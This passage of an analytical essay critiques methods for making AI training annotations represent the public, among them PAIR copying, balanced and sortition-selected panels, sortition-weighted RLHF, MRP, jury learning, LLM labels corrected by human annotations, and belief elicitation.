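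The simulation shows that copying restored the overall level of the predictions, but not that it clearly improved the predictions for individual tweets. The overall level matters for estimating how much of a platform's content the public would find offensive, but a moderator deciding whether to remove a particular post needs the individual prediction. In the abstract, Eckman and colleagues still write that PAIR "corrects these calibration problems", which is too broad after the revision.

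Mean calibration bias also barely reflects the noise that copying adds to individual labels. Each copied annotation makes one person's judgment count twice, so the label for a single tweet is noisier than it would be with three new B annotations. This noise averages out across thousands of tweets, so the close match between the copied and representative data is weak evidence that copying is as good as recruiting new annotators.

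### The weak result for hate speech

For hate speech, copying improved neither calibration nor F1. The results were unstable, and for β between 0.10 and 0.20 the representative data gave the largest calibration error of the four, which is odd because they are supposed to be the ideal.

Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's design combined with the rarity of hate speech, which they put at 16.7% of annotations. They suggest that having so few yes answers may have hidden the effect of the annotator mix.

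The 16.7% figure for hate speech does not fit the data. In the five task layouts of Kern and colleagues, between 26.8% and 33.5% of annotations marked hate speech, about 30% overall. Drawing 12 of every 15 annotations at random would not change that rate much. The figure also does not fit the paper's own chart of the simulated annotations, whose scale runs from 24% to 34%. At β = 0.05, no dataset's expected rate can differ from the average p by more than 2.5 points, so an average of 16.7% would put some of the points far below the bottom of the chart. The mix of annotators also changed the hate-speech data nearly as much as the offensive-language data, where the scale runs from 44% to 56%, so it seems unlikely that the scarcity of hate-speech annotations hid the effect.

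Another explanation is that the benchmark is wrong. Hate-speech shares cluster near zero, where the simulation can raise group B's probability by the full β but can't lower group A's by the same amount. If p is 0 and β is 0.20, people in A say yes 0% of the time and people in B 20%, so the simulated population says yes 10% of the time. The published formula still compares the model with p, so it penalises a model that correctly learns the simulated population's views.

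This can even reverse the ranking. Suppose that half the tweets have a p of 0 and half a p of 50%, again with β = 0.20:

| Dataset | Overall rate | Error against the average p (25%) | Error against the simulated population (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A + 6B, or 6A + 3B with B copied | 30% | 5 points | 0 points |
| 6A + 3B | 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 9A + 3B | 22.5% | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |

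Judged against p, the uncorrected pool looks perfect and the representative one looks worst.

The real data show the same pattern, though less strongly. Eckman and colleagues note that the rate of hate speech in the representative and copied datasets rises with β, and they attribute the rise to the floor at zero, but they do not connect it to the calibration result. Judging by the ends of the chart's scale, the rate reaches about 34% in the representative data and falls to about 24% in the most lopsided data. Against a benchmark of 30%, the representative data are about 4 points too high and the most lopsided data about 6 points too low. The floor removes most of the representative data's advantage, but something else must have put them last. It would be enough for all the models to tend to predict slightly too high, since 2 extra points would turn errors of 4 and 6 into 6 and 4. A chance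 difference between the training and test tweets could contribute to this tendency.

This explanation assumes that the code follows the published formula and uses p as the benchmark. If the code instead uses the simulated annotations of the representative dataset, the benchmark already includes the floor and the explanation fails. The Social Data Science + AI Lab lists the code as public on its GitHub page, so readers can check which benchmark it uses. The code should also clarify the revised paper's mention of selecting a "2,500 training subset", which is hard to reconcile with datasets of 3,000 tweets.

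If the benchmark is p, the hate-speech result is weak evidence against copying. Unlike the lopsided annotations, the copied ones had about the right rate for the population that the simulation actually created.

### Difficult tweets

The main simulation shifts every tweet by the same β, which Eckman and colleagues consider too simple. They expect annotators' characteristics to matter more when a tweet is ambiguous, because people rely more on personal rules of thumb when information is unclear. They therefore repeated the training and the tests on tweets with p between 0.4 and 0.6, where 5, 6 or 7 of the 12 annotators said yes. That left 267 tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech.

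On these tweets, the representative and copied data gave lower calibration errors than the lopsided data for offensive language, with no difference in F1. For hate speech, there were signs of improvement on both measures. Eckman and colleagues take this as evidence that rarity caused the earlier failure. But, as they point out, restricting p to the middle of the range also keeps every probability away from 0 and 1. The same improvement would therefore be just as expected if the floor had caused the earlier failure.

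The errors are also surprisingly small. If no limits applied, the 9A + 3B data should be off by the full 15 points at β = 0.30, and the chart of the offensive-language annotations runs from 50% down to 35%. But the scale for the models' calibration errors ends at 0.05. The models' predictions seem to have shifted only about a third as much as their training data.

The models may have had too little training. The published settings gradually raise the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, over the first 500 steps. If two-thirds of the 267 tweets went into training, as in the main experiment, five passes through 12 annotations per tweet in batches of 32 would take about 335 steps, so training would have stopped before the learning rate reached its full value. The lack of a difference in F1 also fits this explanation, because at β = 0.30 a model that had fully learned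 the 6A + 3B data would put all these tweets below 50% and flag none of them.

The same split would leave only about 45 offensive-language tweets for testing. The direction of the result favours copying, but it's weak evidence for Eckman and colleagues' claim that PAIR works well on the tweets where developers most need it.

### Limits of the simulation

Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators do not fall into two uniform types. In the simulation, an annotator's type, A or B, was the only cause of systematic disagreement, and the weights were based on those same two types. These conditions were nearly ideal for copying. With real people, it is hard to know which characteristics affect the annotations, and some annotators give false information about themselves.

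The simulation could have used annotators' real characteristics. The dataset's page, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, lists each annotator's age, education, ethnicity and party, and details such as whether they had been the target of online hate. A test with groups based on these characteristics would have been more realistic but harder to score, because nobody knows how the whole American public would judge each tweet.

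The scaled weights were exactly 1 and 2, so the simulation also did not test the effects of rounding or of copying annotations 10 or 20 times.

Eckman and colleagues created each dataset only once to save computation. The five seeds therefore show how much the results vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary with a new random draw of annotations. This matters little for the main offensive-language result, because chance moves the overall rate in 24,000 independent training annotations by only about 0.3 percentage points. For the difficult tweets, chance moves the rate by about 1 point, compared with calibration errors of at most about 5 points. The copied data vary somewhat more because they contain fewer independent annotations.

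The simulation covers only yes/no labels. Eckman and colleagues warn that tasks with more categories may show different patterns of bias, and they did not test preference data.

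## The case for a balanced panel of annotators

In the PAIR simulation, copying annotations was meant to approximate a representative dataset. Supporters of a balanced panel would collect such a dataset from the start, so every annotator would count equally. They would either set quotas during recruitment or select a balanced subset of volunteers.

A balanced panel has the greatest advantage over weighting or copying when a group is scarce in the pool. If only 10 of 100 annotations come from group B, but B makes up 60% of the population, weighting makes those 10 judgments represent most of the population. A balanced panel of the same size has 60 judgments from B, though it requires recruiting more people from that group. It also captures more of the disagreement within B, which copying can't add.

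The case for a balanced panel is also political. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators: they can extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or hold real authority over how the system behaves. In the last role they resemble a "mini-legislature", whose decisions bind the developer because its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound. This argument doesn't apply to every task, since a developer who wants annotators to apply company policy should choose people who know the policy. It also doesn't rule out weights, since the paper accepts that a developer may have reason to weight annotations by group as well.

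There is some evidence that the choice of panel affects how well a chatbot suits people outside it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups of raters, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how much everyone else liked that model. Larger groups made better choices for the whole sample. In the US data, groups of 100 men made worse choices for everyone than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 White raters, however, seemed to serve the US sample as a whole slightly better than mixed groups, while leaving non-White raters worse off. A developer who looks only at average satisfaction could therefore miss the harm that a balanced panel should prevent.

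### Recruiting to quotas

PRISM also shows how hard it is to fill quotas. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, which offered samples matched to the British and American censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. They requested 300 people per country but got 341 and 386, because cyberattacks interrupted some participants, who returned after replacements had taken their places. Prolific doesn't match combinations of characteristics, and when places fill slowly, such as those for people over 65, it gives them to other groups.

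The sample's demographics differed from the census, so Kirk and colleagues selected a more balanced subset. For each combination of age, ethnicity and gender, they tried to draw the number of people the census implied. Sometimes that number was a fraction, such as 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24, and sometimes the sample had nobody to draw, as with Asian women aged 45 to 54. The subsets contain 243 British and 230 American raters, and some groups' shares are still wrong by about 7 percentage points. The British subset has too few people over 65, and the American one has too many White people. Kirk and colleagues point out that discarding people improves the match on recorded characteristics but shrinks the sample, which worsens the match on everything else. They did not balance education, income or politics.

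These subsets are a small part of PRISM. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study with 530 participants, about 66% of the original 1,500 were under 45 and 65% were White.

Meta also had trouble getting a balanced panel, even with more money. Its Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues collected in 2025, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues wanted the annotators to match each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, education and ethnicity. The recruiting company could usually invite the right mix of people, but those who did the work were a different mix. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Annotators over 55 had so much difficulty with the software that they needed help by video call.

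A second round of recruitment targeted the missing groups. Even then, Zhang and colleagues had to select a balanced subset of 2,215 people, which left out 39% of the annotators. Age, gender and ethnicity in this subset are within 5% of their targets, except for people over 55 in France and Italy, who are within 10%. Education was too difficult to balance, partly because all the instructions were in English. In the American subset, about 77% have finished college, and 9% have no more than a secondary education. Zhang and colleagues also recorded political views but didn't balance them. About 34% of the American subset lean left and 15% lean right. The researchers warn users not to treat the balanced subset as fully representative.

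The same project did obtain nationally representative samples for a simpler task. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the five countries, matched on education and region as well as age and gender. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose the best of four answers to each, which produced 300,000 choices in total, more than Community Alignment contains. But the survey used only 60 prompts, far too few for training a general chatbot, and its participants didn't complete ten practice tasks or write their own prompts. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter may be too pessimistic about representative recruitment for short tasks that resemble a survey, but recruitment for both datasets supports their view for longer work. Matching on recorded traits also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the matched polls of the 2024 election showed.

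### Selecting a panel by lottery

Zhang and colleagues chose their balanced subset with an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary people who deliberate on a public question. Organisers typically invite thousands of people at random, then select the panel by lottery from those who volunteer, a practice called sortition. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, explain how quotas constrain the lottery. A quota sets the minimum and maximum number of panel members with a characteristic, for example between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40. Usually a great many panels satisfy all the quotas, and the lottery assigns each a probability. A volunteer's selection probability is the total probability of the panels that include that person.

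Ideally, every volunteer would have the same chance of selection, but quotas make this impossible when the pool is lopsided. Suppose that 75 A people and 25 B people volunteer for a panel of 40 with 20 from each group. Each A person then has a 27% chance and each B person an 80% chance. With several overlapping quotas, many lotteries are possible. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, finds the one that makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then raises the second lowest as far as it can, and so on. In nine of ten real pools, an older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance. Under LEXIMIN, the volunteer least likely to be chosen in each pool had between 26% and 65% of the chance that a lottery without quotas would give.

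LEXIMIN places no limit on high selection probabilities, which makes it very vulnerable to volunteers who misreport their characteristics, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). Paid annotators have a motive to claim membership of a scarce group if this brings them work. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that the lottery also uses only a few of the possible panels, so some people are nearly always selected together. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, they found that no panel in the lottery met many of the omitted quotas. A panel that meets all its quotas can therefore still badly misrepresent the population on a characteristic that has no quota.

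### Hard and soft panels

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells apply LEXIMIN to PRISM. Their target population is US adults, and they set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas within a 10% tolerance had 145 members.

They use the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they draw one panel and train only on its members' preferences, which come to 5,737 pairs of answers. For the "soft panel", they keep all 1,394 raters and 57,750 pairs and weight each rater by their selection probability. In both cases they divide a rater's weight by the number of pairs that person supplied, so that people who rated more answers don't have more influence.

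The lottery's selection probabilities are used directly as weights, whereas survey statisticians divide by selection probabilities, because the two kinds of probability measure different things. Survey statisticians use the chance of getting into the data, so someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance represents 1,000 people, and someone with a 3 in 1,000 chance represents about 333. The lottery's probabilities are the chances of moving from the data to a balanced panel, and they are high for the groups that rarely got into the data. If A people are three times as likely as B people to join the pool, dividing by the chance of joining gives each B person three times the weight of an A person. Multiplying by the lottery's probabilities, 80% for B and 27% for A, has the same effect. Dividing by them would reduce B's share of the total weight from 25% in the uncorrected pool to 10%.

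For one set of strata with exact quotas, the selection probability in stratum s is

πₛ = (k / n) × (Pₛ / Sₛ)

where k is the size of the panel and n the size of the pool. This is the post-stratification weight multiplied by a constant. With seven overlapping characteristics the match is no longer exact, and the soft panel resembles raking, because the quotas apply to each characteristic separately. It also has a built-in limit on the weights. No probability can exceed 1 and the average is 145/1,394, or about 10%, so nobody can count for more than 9.6 times the average rater.

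Sana, Wu and Wells prove that the soft panel's training loss equals the hard panel's loss averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. Let Lᵢ be the model's average loss on the pairs from rater i. For a particular panel, the hard loss is the sum of its members' Lᵢ divided by k. Rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ, so the average over all draws is

(1/k) Σ πᵢLᵢ

with the sum now running over all raters. The probabilities add up to k, because every panel has k members, so this expression is the weighted average that the soft panel uses. For example, suppose a panel of two needs one A person and one B person, and the pool contains A₁, A₂ and B. The lottery draws A₁ with B half the time and A₂ with B the other half. The selection probabilities are ½, ½ and 1, and weighting the three losses in those proportions gives the average of the two panels.

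Their abstract presents the results as support for enforcing representativeness when preferences are collected, "rather than post-hoc correction". But the hard panel is also a post-hoc correction, because PRISM had already been collected. The experiment compares balancing the data by discarding about 90% of the pairs with weighting the pairs, and it doesn't test recruitment.

### Results

Sana, Wu and Wells trained small Llama models with direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a chatbot to match people's choices without a separate scoring model. They trained one version on all of PRISM, unweighted, and another on Kirk and colleagues' balanced subset of 230 American raters. They tested the models using 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle and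 ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

The table shows results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. A model's score is the average number of the other four models that GPT-5.2 ranked below it. The number of passes is how many times training used each pair on average, which follows from the training settings.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes | Score |
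|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| Balanced US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the soft panel beat the unweighted data 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%), so weighting made a small difference, barely distinguishable from none. The hard panel made a much larger difference, beating the unweighted data 61.8% of the time. It also beat the US subset 57.6% of the time.

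The order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Sana, Wu and Wells conclude that the advantage of their panels grows with model size. The soft panel's lead over the unweighted data rose from 0.038 to 0.045 and then 0.076 points. The hard panel's lead over the same data rose from 0.49 to 0.56 points, then fell to 0.53, though its lead over the US subset grew from 0.16 to 0.34. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest comes from a different Llama release than the other two.

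### Why the hard panel might have won

If the two losses agree on average, the hard panel's large lead over the soft panel needs an explanation. Statistically, the soft panel should do better, because it has the same target and uses ten times as much data.

The result may be due to luck, because the proof concerns the average over all panels and Sana, Wu and Wells drew only one. Another panel of 145 people might have scored higher or lower. The confidence intervals don't reflect this because they measure how much the results vary between questions and rankings. Measuring how much the choice of raters matters would require drawing more panels and training on each.

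Repetition is a second possible explanation. All the models received the same number of training steps, so each of the hard panel's pairs came up about 20 times and each of the full dataset's only twice. Among the trained models, scores rise with the number of passes. Sana, Wu and Wells noticed that the smaller datasets changed the model more. The total change to the model's parameters was about 15% larger with the hard panel than with the unweighted data, and 21% larger with the US subset. They retrained the hard-panel and US-subset models with fewer steps to make the changes about equal. The models' order stayed the same, and the hard panel's lead over the soft panel fell only from 0.45 to 0.43 points.

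This check makes it unlikely that the size of the change explains the result, especially as the US subset changed the model most and still came second. But it doesn't equalise repetition, because the retrained hard panel still went through its pairs about 12 times. A better control would be to train a model for the same number of steps on annotations from 145 raters drawn at random from the whole pool. If that model also beat the soft panel, representativeness would not be the reason for the hard panel's advantage.

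The soft panel may also have received less weighting than intended. Training works through the data in small batches, and Sana, Wu and Wells divide each batch's weighted loss by the batch's total weight to keep the training steps a similar size. In a batch of one pair, the weight cancels out. If a pool is 75% A and 25% B, and the weights should give B half the influence, B gets 34% on average in batches of two and 49% in batches of 32. The step count implies about 33 pairs per update, but programs often split an update into smaller batches to save memory. If the loss was divided by the total weight of each smaller batch, much of the weighting would have disappeared, which could explain why the soft panel did so little better than the unweighted data.

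Some of the small 2-point gain could come from limiting the influence of prolific raters rather than from balancing demographics. The soft panel sets each rater's influence by their selection probability, regardless of how many pairs they supplied, but Sana, Wu and Wells don't describe a similar adjustment for the unweighted data.

Sana, Wu and Wells suggest that the hard panel does better than the US subset because LEXIMIN protects people with rare combinations of characteristics and gives equal chances to people with the same characteristics. Neither property can explain why the hard panel also does better than the soft panel, whose weights come from the same LEXIMIN lottery.

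The AI judge is another source of doubt. GPT-5.2's five rankings of each set of answers agreed well, which shows that it is consistent, but no people checked whether its rankings matched their own. Answer length is unlikely to explain the results. Longer answers won 53.7% of comparisons, so for length alone to produce the soft panel's 52.0% win rate, its answers would have to be longer about 77% of the time. Length alone could not produce the hard panel's 61.8% even if its answers were always longer. Fluency is harder to rule out. The models started with no training in conversation, so one that picked up more chatbot habits might have ranked higher whatever values it had learned.

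The hard panel's make-up also complicates the claim that it won by representing Americans. It has roughly the American proportions of married people and graduates, but only 56 of its 145 members belonged to PRISM's US study group, while 27 were in the British group and the rest came from elsewhere. Sana, Wu and Wells accepted this to keep the pool large enough for seven sets of quotas. The US subset was recruited entirely through the American study, yet it scored lower than the hard panel on principles that Americans had chosen. Perhaps matching religion and education matters more than matching nationality, but the extra passes through the hard panel's data could equally explain the difference.

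### When raters choose the questions

PRISM's raters also wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Selecting or weighting raters therefore changes the prompts in the training data as well as the judgments.

Different groups tend to raise different topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether characteristics such as age, gender and region predicted who raised them. About 11% of the associations were statistically significant at the 1% level, far more than chance would produce. Older people asked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. The groups' topics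 still overlapped a lot. For example, one group of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious people.

Giving older raters more weight would thus train the model more on conversations about elections, even if people of all ages preferred the same answers. This may suit a developer who wants the training conversations to resemble those of the whole population. But in an experiment on whose judgments a model learns, a change in the model's behaviour could come from the new mix of topics rather than from older raters' preferences. Researchers can't separate the two effects in PRISM by comparing different raters' judgments of the same item, since each prompt has only one rater.

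Community Alignment is better suited to such a test. Its annotators wrote some prompts and also judged a fixed set, and at least 10 people rated each of 2,582 prompts. A researcher could compare a balanced panel, a random panel of the same size and the weighted full pool on those 2,582 prompts alone, so that every model learned from the same prompts.

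## The case for estimating each group's labels and weighting the predictions

Weighting, copying and balanced panels set the mix of annotators before training, so the resulting model has one set of population shares built into it. The alternative is to keep the groups separate during training, predict how each group would label a new item, and weight those predictions by population share. For the post about the politician's accent, such a model would predict that 30% of A people and 80% of B people would call it offensive. With two equal strata, the combined figure is 55%, the same as weighting the annotations gives.

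The shares are applied only in the last step, so they are easy to change. If the developer moves the classifier to a forum where B people are 20% of users, the combined prediction becomes 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%, without retraining. The separate predictions also show the 50-point gap between the groups, whereas a single figure of 55% could also describe two groups that agree. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that this matters because developers often reuse datasets they did not collect and don't know whether a group they care about disagrees with the labels. The shares can also vary by item, for example to give women more influence over posts about women's issues.

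### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Political scientists use this approach to estimate opinion in small areas, such as American states, from national surveys. Their standard method is multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes in two steps. Researchers first fit a model that predicts people's answers from their characteristics. They then average the predictions for every combination of characteristics, called a cell, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

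The "multilevel" part concerns cells with few people, whose estimates the model pulls toward the rest of the data. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, gives a formula for the simplest version, which is equivalent to

estimate for a cell = [n / (n + r)] × the cell's own rate + [r / (n + r)] × μ

Here n is the number of answers in the cell and μ is an average of the cells' rates in which each cell counts in proportion to n / (n + r). The constant r is the variance of answers within cells divided by the variance of the true rates between cells. If the cells differ greatly, r is small and each cell mostly keeps its own rate. The model normally estimates r from the data, but suppose that it is 10 and that 82 people have annotated a post:

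| Cell | Annotations | "Offensive" | Weight on own rate | Model's estimate | Population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 40 | 30% | 0.80 | 33.8% | 20% |
| Under 40, no degree | 30 | 50% | 0.75 | 49.7% | 20% |
| 40 and over, degree | 10 | 60% | 0.50 | 54.4% | 20% |
| 40 and over, no degree | 2 | 100% | 0.17 | 57.3% | 40% |

The common average, μ, is 48.8%. Averaging the model's estimates by population share gives 50.5%, while ordinary post-stratification, which uses the cells' own rates, gives 68%. Two people account for 40 of those 68 points. If one of them had said no, the post-stratified figure would have fallen by 20 points and the model's by about 5.

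Real models use regression to find a better target than the common average. Among the younger annotators, people without degrees said yes 20 points more often than graduates, and among graduates, older people said yes 30 points more often than younger ones. If the two effects add up, the expected rate for the last cell, older people without degrees, is 80%. Pulling that cell's estimate toward 80% instead of 48.8% gives about 83% for the cell and 61% for the population. The regression would give an estimate for the cell even if it had no annotations. But the cell's two annotations are far too few to test whether the effects add up, and the choice of model has changed the result by more than 10 points.

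Sparse cells are normal once a developer uses several characteristics. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) describes a sample of 2,002 people in which most cells were sparse or empty. According to *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019), simple post-stratification usually deals with this by merging cells or matching each characteristic separately, as raking does. MRP avoids both, but it still needs the population share of every cell.

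### The dispute among survey statisticians

Gelman's article opens with "Survey weighting is a mess." His main complaint is that building weights requires many arbitrary choices, such as which characteristics to include, which cells to merge and how far to limit large weights. Standard errors are also hard to calculate, and it is often unclear how to use weights for anything more complicated than an average. Modelling works better with many small cells. Gelman cites successful estimates of state opinion from national polls, which used 3,200 cells (64 demographic categories in each of 50 states).

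The article also shows that regression with a separate, unpooled estimate for each cell gives exactly the same answer as post-stratification. With pooling, the simple model is equivalent to weighting with less extreme weights. In the example above, each of the two people in the smallest cell has a post-stratification weight of 16.4 but an implied weight of only 4.3 under the model. For a few large strata, then, a developer gains little accuracy from modelling.

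Gelman admitted that modelling had not solved every problem. In a New York survey, the estimated rise in the share of adults in good or excellent health between 1999 and 2001 was 3.4 percentage points using weighted averages and 6.6 using a regression. Gelman found the weighted figure more believable. Little (2007), in *Comment*, suspected that the figures were not comparable, because only the regression had adjusted the change for demographic differences.

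Otherwise, Little supported Gelman. He argued that statisticians should leave the population shares alone, since they are known, and improve the estimates for the cells. Weighting "totally fails" if a cell has people in the population but none in the sample, and merging it with another cell relies on the unstated assumption that the two have the same average.

Other statisticians defended weights. "I do not think that survey weighting is a mess," Lohr wrote in another *Comment* (2007). Lohr mainly objected that the weights implied by Gelman's models change with the question, so estimates can contradict each other. For example, estimates of medical spending by men and by women might not add up to the estimated total. Official statisticians also need a method they can defend to politicians who hoped for a different result. A developer whose classifier removes people's posts similarly needs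 a method they can defend.

Breidt and Opsomer pointed out in their *Comment* (2007) that the people who run a survey know most about who responded, and can supply weights to analysts who may not see respondents' personal details. Pfeffermann added in his *Comment* (2007) that weights offer some protection if the analyst has chosen the wrong regression model. Bell and Cohen argued in their *Comment* (2007) that either method can work well, and that the important decision is which characteristics and combinations to include. They recommended those that predict the answer.

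Gelman accepted in his *Rejoinder* (2007) that statisticians already had "two serviceable methods" and that regression was also a mess, though a more familiar one. The remaining objection to weighting was that it cannot handle empty cells. Developers therefore have a reason to model the groups when they need many small cells, but not when they have two or three large strata.

### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks in 2022. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Their model predicts how each of those people would rate a new comment. It combines three sets of numbers, which represent the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups. BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, produces the numbers for the comment. The group numbers draw on everyone in a group, which helps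 when an individual has rated only about 20 comments. The annotator numbers represent how that person differs from the group. A network designed for recommendation systems then predicts the rating from all three sets.

The developer then specifies a jury, normally of 12, by assigning characteristics to its seats. For example, six seats might go to women and six to men. The program fills the seats at random with matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result, along with how often the juries disagreed. The jury need not match the population. A jury of 12 can match it only roughly, because each seat counts for 8.3% of the average. A developer who wants exact population shares can apply them directly to the groups' average predictions.

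On 5,000 new comments, jury learning's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction. Jury learning reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators. On 550 comments with ten annotators each, it predicted the average rating with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

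These results overstate the benefit for a developer whose target is the whole population. The model had already learned from the annotators whose ratings it predicted, but almost nobody in the population is in the dataset. When Gordon and colleagues removed the annotators' identities and left only their groups, the error rose to 0.81, so most of the improvement over 0.90 came from knowing the individuals. The ten-person result has the same limitation, since they attribute the gain to knowing which ten people had rated each comment.

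They also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors in the original data and reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. It is unclear how many reversals came from the choice of jurors, because the comparison also changed the model. Running a jury with the dataset's original make-up through the same model would have separated the two effects.

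Later systems apply the same idea with different models. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) matched or beat jury learning with a network that trains about twice as fast. The gains were clearest on a safety dataset whose annotators often disagreed. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) found that information about annotators' characteristics improved predictions more clearly for groups and the population than for individuals. This is encouraging for population estimates, but researchers disagree about how well such characteristics predict labels. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), for instance, found a benefit on toxicity data where an earlier study that used separate network layers for each group had found none.

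*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends juries to preference data. It estimates each annotator's values from 20 comparisons, then combines the preferences of 30 jurors with a voting rule. Its test of juries from different historical periods used simulated annotators with hand-specified values, so it doesn't show how well such juries represent real groups.

### Language-model labels corrected by people

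A developer with few annotations from a group might ask a language model to imitate its members. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tests a more cautious method that uses human annotations to correct the model's errors. Suppose the model estimates that older people would call 40% of comments offensive, but a sample of their annotations shows that this estimate is 15 points too high. The simplest form of the correction subtracts those 15 points and gives 25%.

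For each of two tasks, they took 1,000 existing human annotations and pretended that they could afford only 200. They drew the first 100 at random and used them to learn which groups the language model judged badly. They then drew the rest in three batches, taking more from those groups. The table shows the average error over 20 trials, in percentage points, with GPT-5.2 as the language model:

| Method | Politeness, age 50+ | Politeness, all ages | Offensiveness, age 50+ | Offensiveness, all ages |
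|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a few examples | 16.3 | 7.5 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.2 told to imitate the annotator's group | 12.9 | 7.0 | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| Corrected by 200 random annotations | 13.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Corrected by 200 targeted annotations | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Human correction greatly reduced the errors for offensiveness but made little difference for politeness. Targeting helped the oldest group slightly but made the average across age groups worse. Targeting also requires a language model that is less accurate for some groups than others. Mehrotra and colleagues found no such differences in datasets on irony and on hate speech about Brexit, so they did not run the method there. Telling a model to imitate a group was especially unreliable. On offensiveness, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error of 48.4 points with this instruction, compared with 5.3 when it saw a few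 examples instead.

The method estimates a group's average over a whole collection of texts. Mehrotra and colleagues say they are not aiming to train better models. A developer could use the method to check whether a classifier's overall level is right for older people, but would still need another source of labels for individual posts.

### Asking annotators what other people would say

Annotators can also report how they expect others to answer, which economists call belief elicitation. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tried this with 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants rated from 0 to 1 how far they agreed that a political statement was an argument, then gave a range for the average rating they expected from other participants. In the first experiment, 1,260 people estimated the average for a group split evenly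 between the parties. In the second, 330 estimated each party's average separately.

The parties differed much less in their beliefs than in their own judgements. In the first experiment, the gap between their median answers was 0.15 for judgements and 0.02 for beliefs on statements with a Democratic slant, and 0.14 and 0.01 on those with a Republican slant. Beliefs also varied less from person to person, so with fewer than 19 annotators per statement, their average belief was closer to the whole sample's average judgement than the average of their own judgements was. When all the annotators came from one party, this held up to about 40 annotators.

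But the parties can agree and both be wrong. For the Democratic statements, the average judgement was 0.72 among Democrats and 0.62 among Republicans, or 0.67 for an evenly split population. Democrats' beliefs averaged 0.59 and Republicans' averaged 0.56, so both parties guessed about 0.1 too low. In the second experiment, participants exaggerated how strongly Republicans would reject these statements, which may explain the low guesses. Adding annotators would not remove a shared error. The same problem makes it risky to fill an empty cell by asking A people how B people would answer, because the result may be a stereotype of B.

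The evidence is also narrow. The main analysis covers four statements, all chosen because the parties had disagreed about them in a pilot study, and Jakobsen and colleagues did not train a model on the answers.

### Where separate estimates fail

A model can estimate an empty cell only by assuming that the cell follows the pattern of the others. Jury learning doesn't allow this. Its software rejects any jury that needs more people of some description than the dataset contains, so Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions. Sparse cells carry a less visible risk. Pulling their estimates toward the rest of the data makes them more stable, but it can also make an under-represented group look more like the majority, which is the error the developer set out to correct.

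Modelling, like weighting, fails when annotators are unlike the rest of their group, as Pfeffermann pointed out for surveys and Gelman agreed. If 80% of people in group B would call the post offensive but only 60% of the group's annotators do, the population estimate will be 45% instead of 55%.

For chatbots, this method only partly removes the need to retrain when the target changes. A developer can recombine the groups' predicted preferences immediately, but a chatbot trained on the old combination will keep its behaviour until the developer retrains it.

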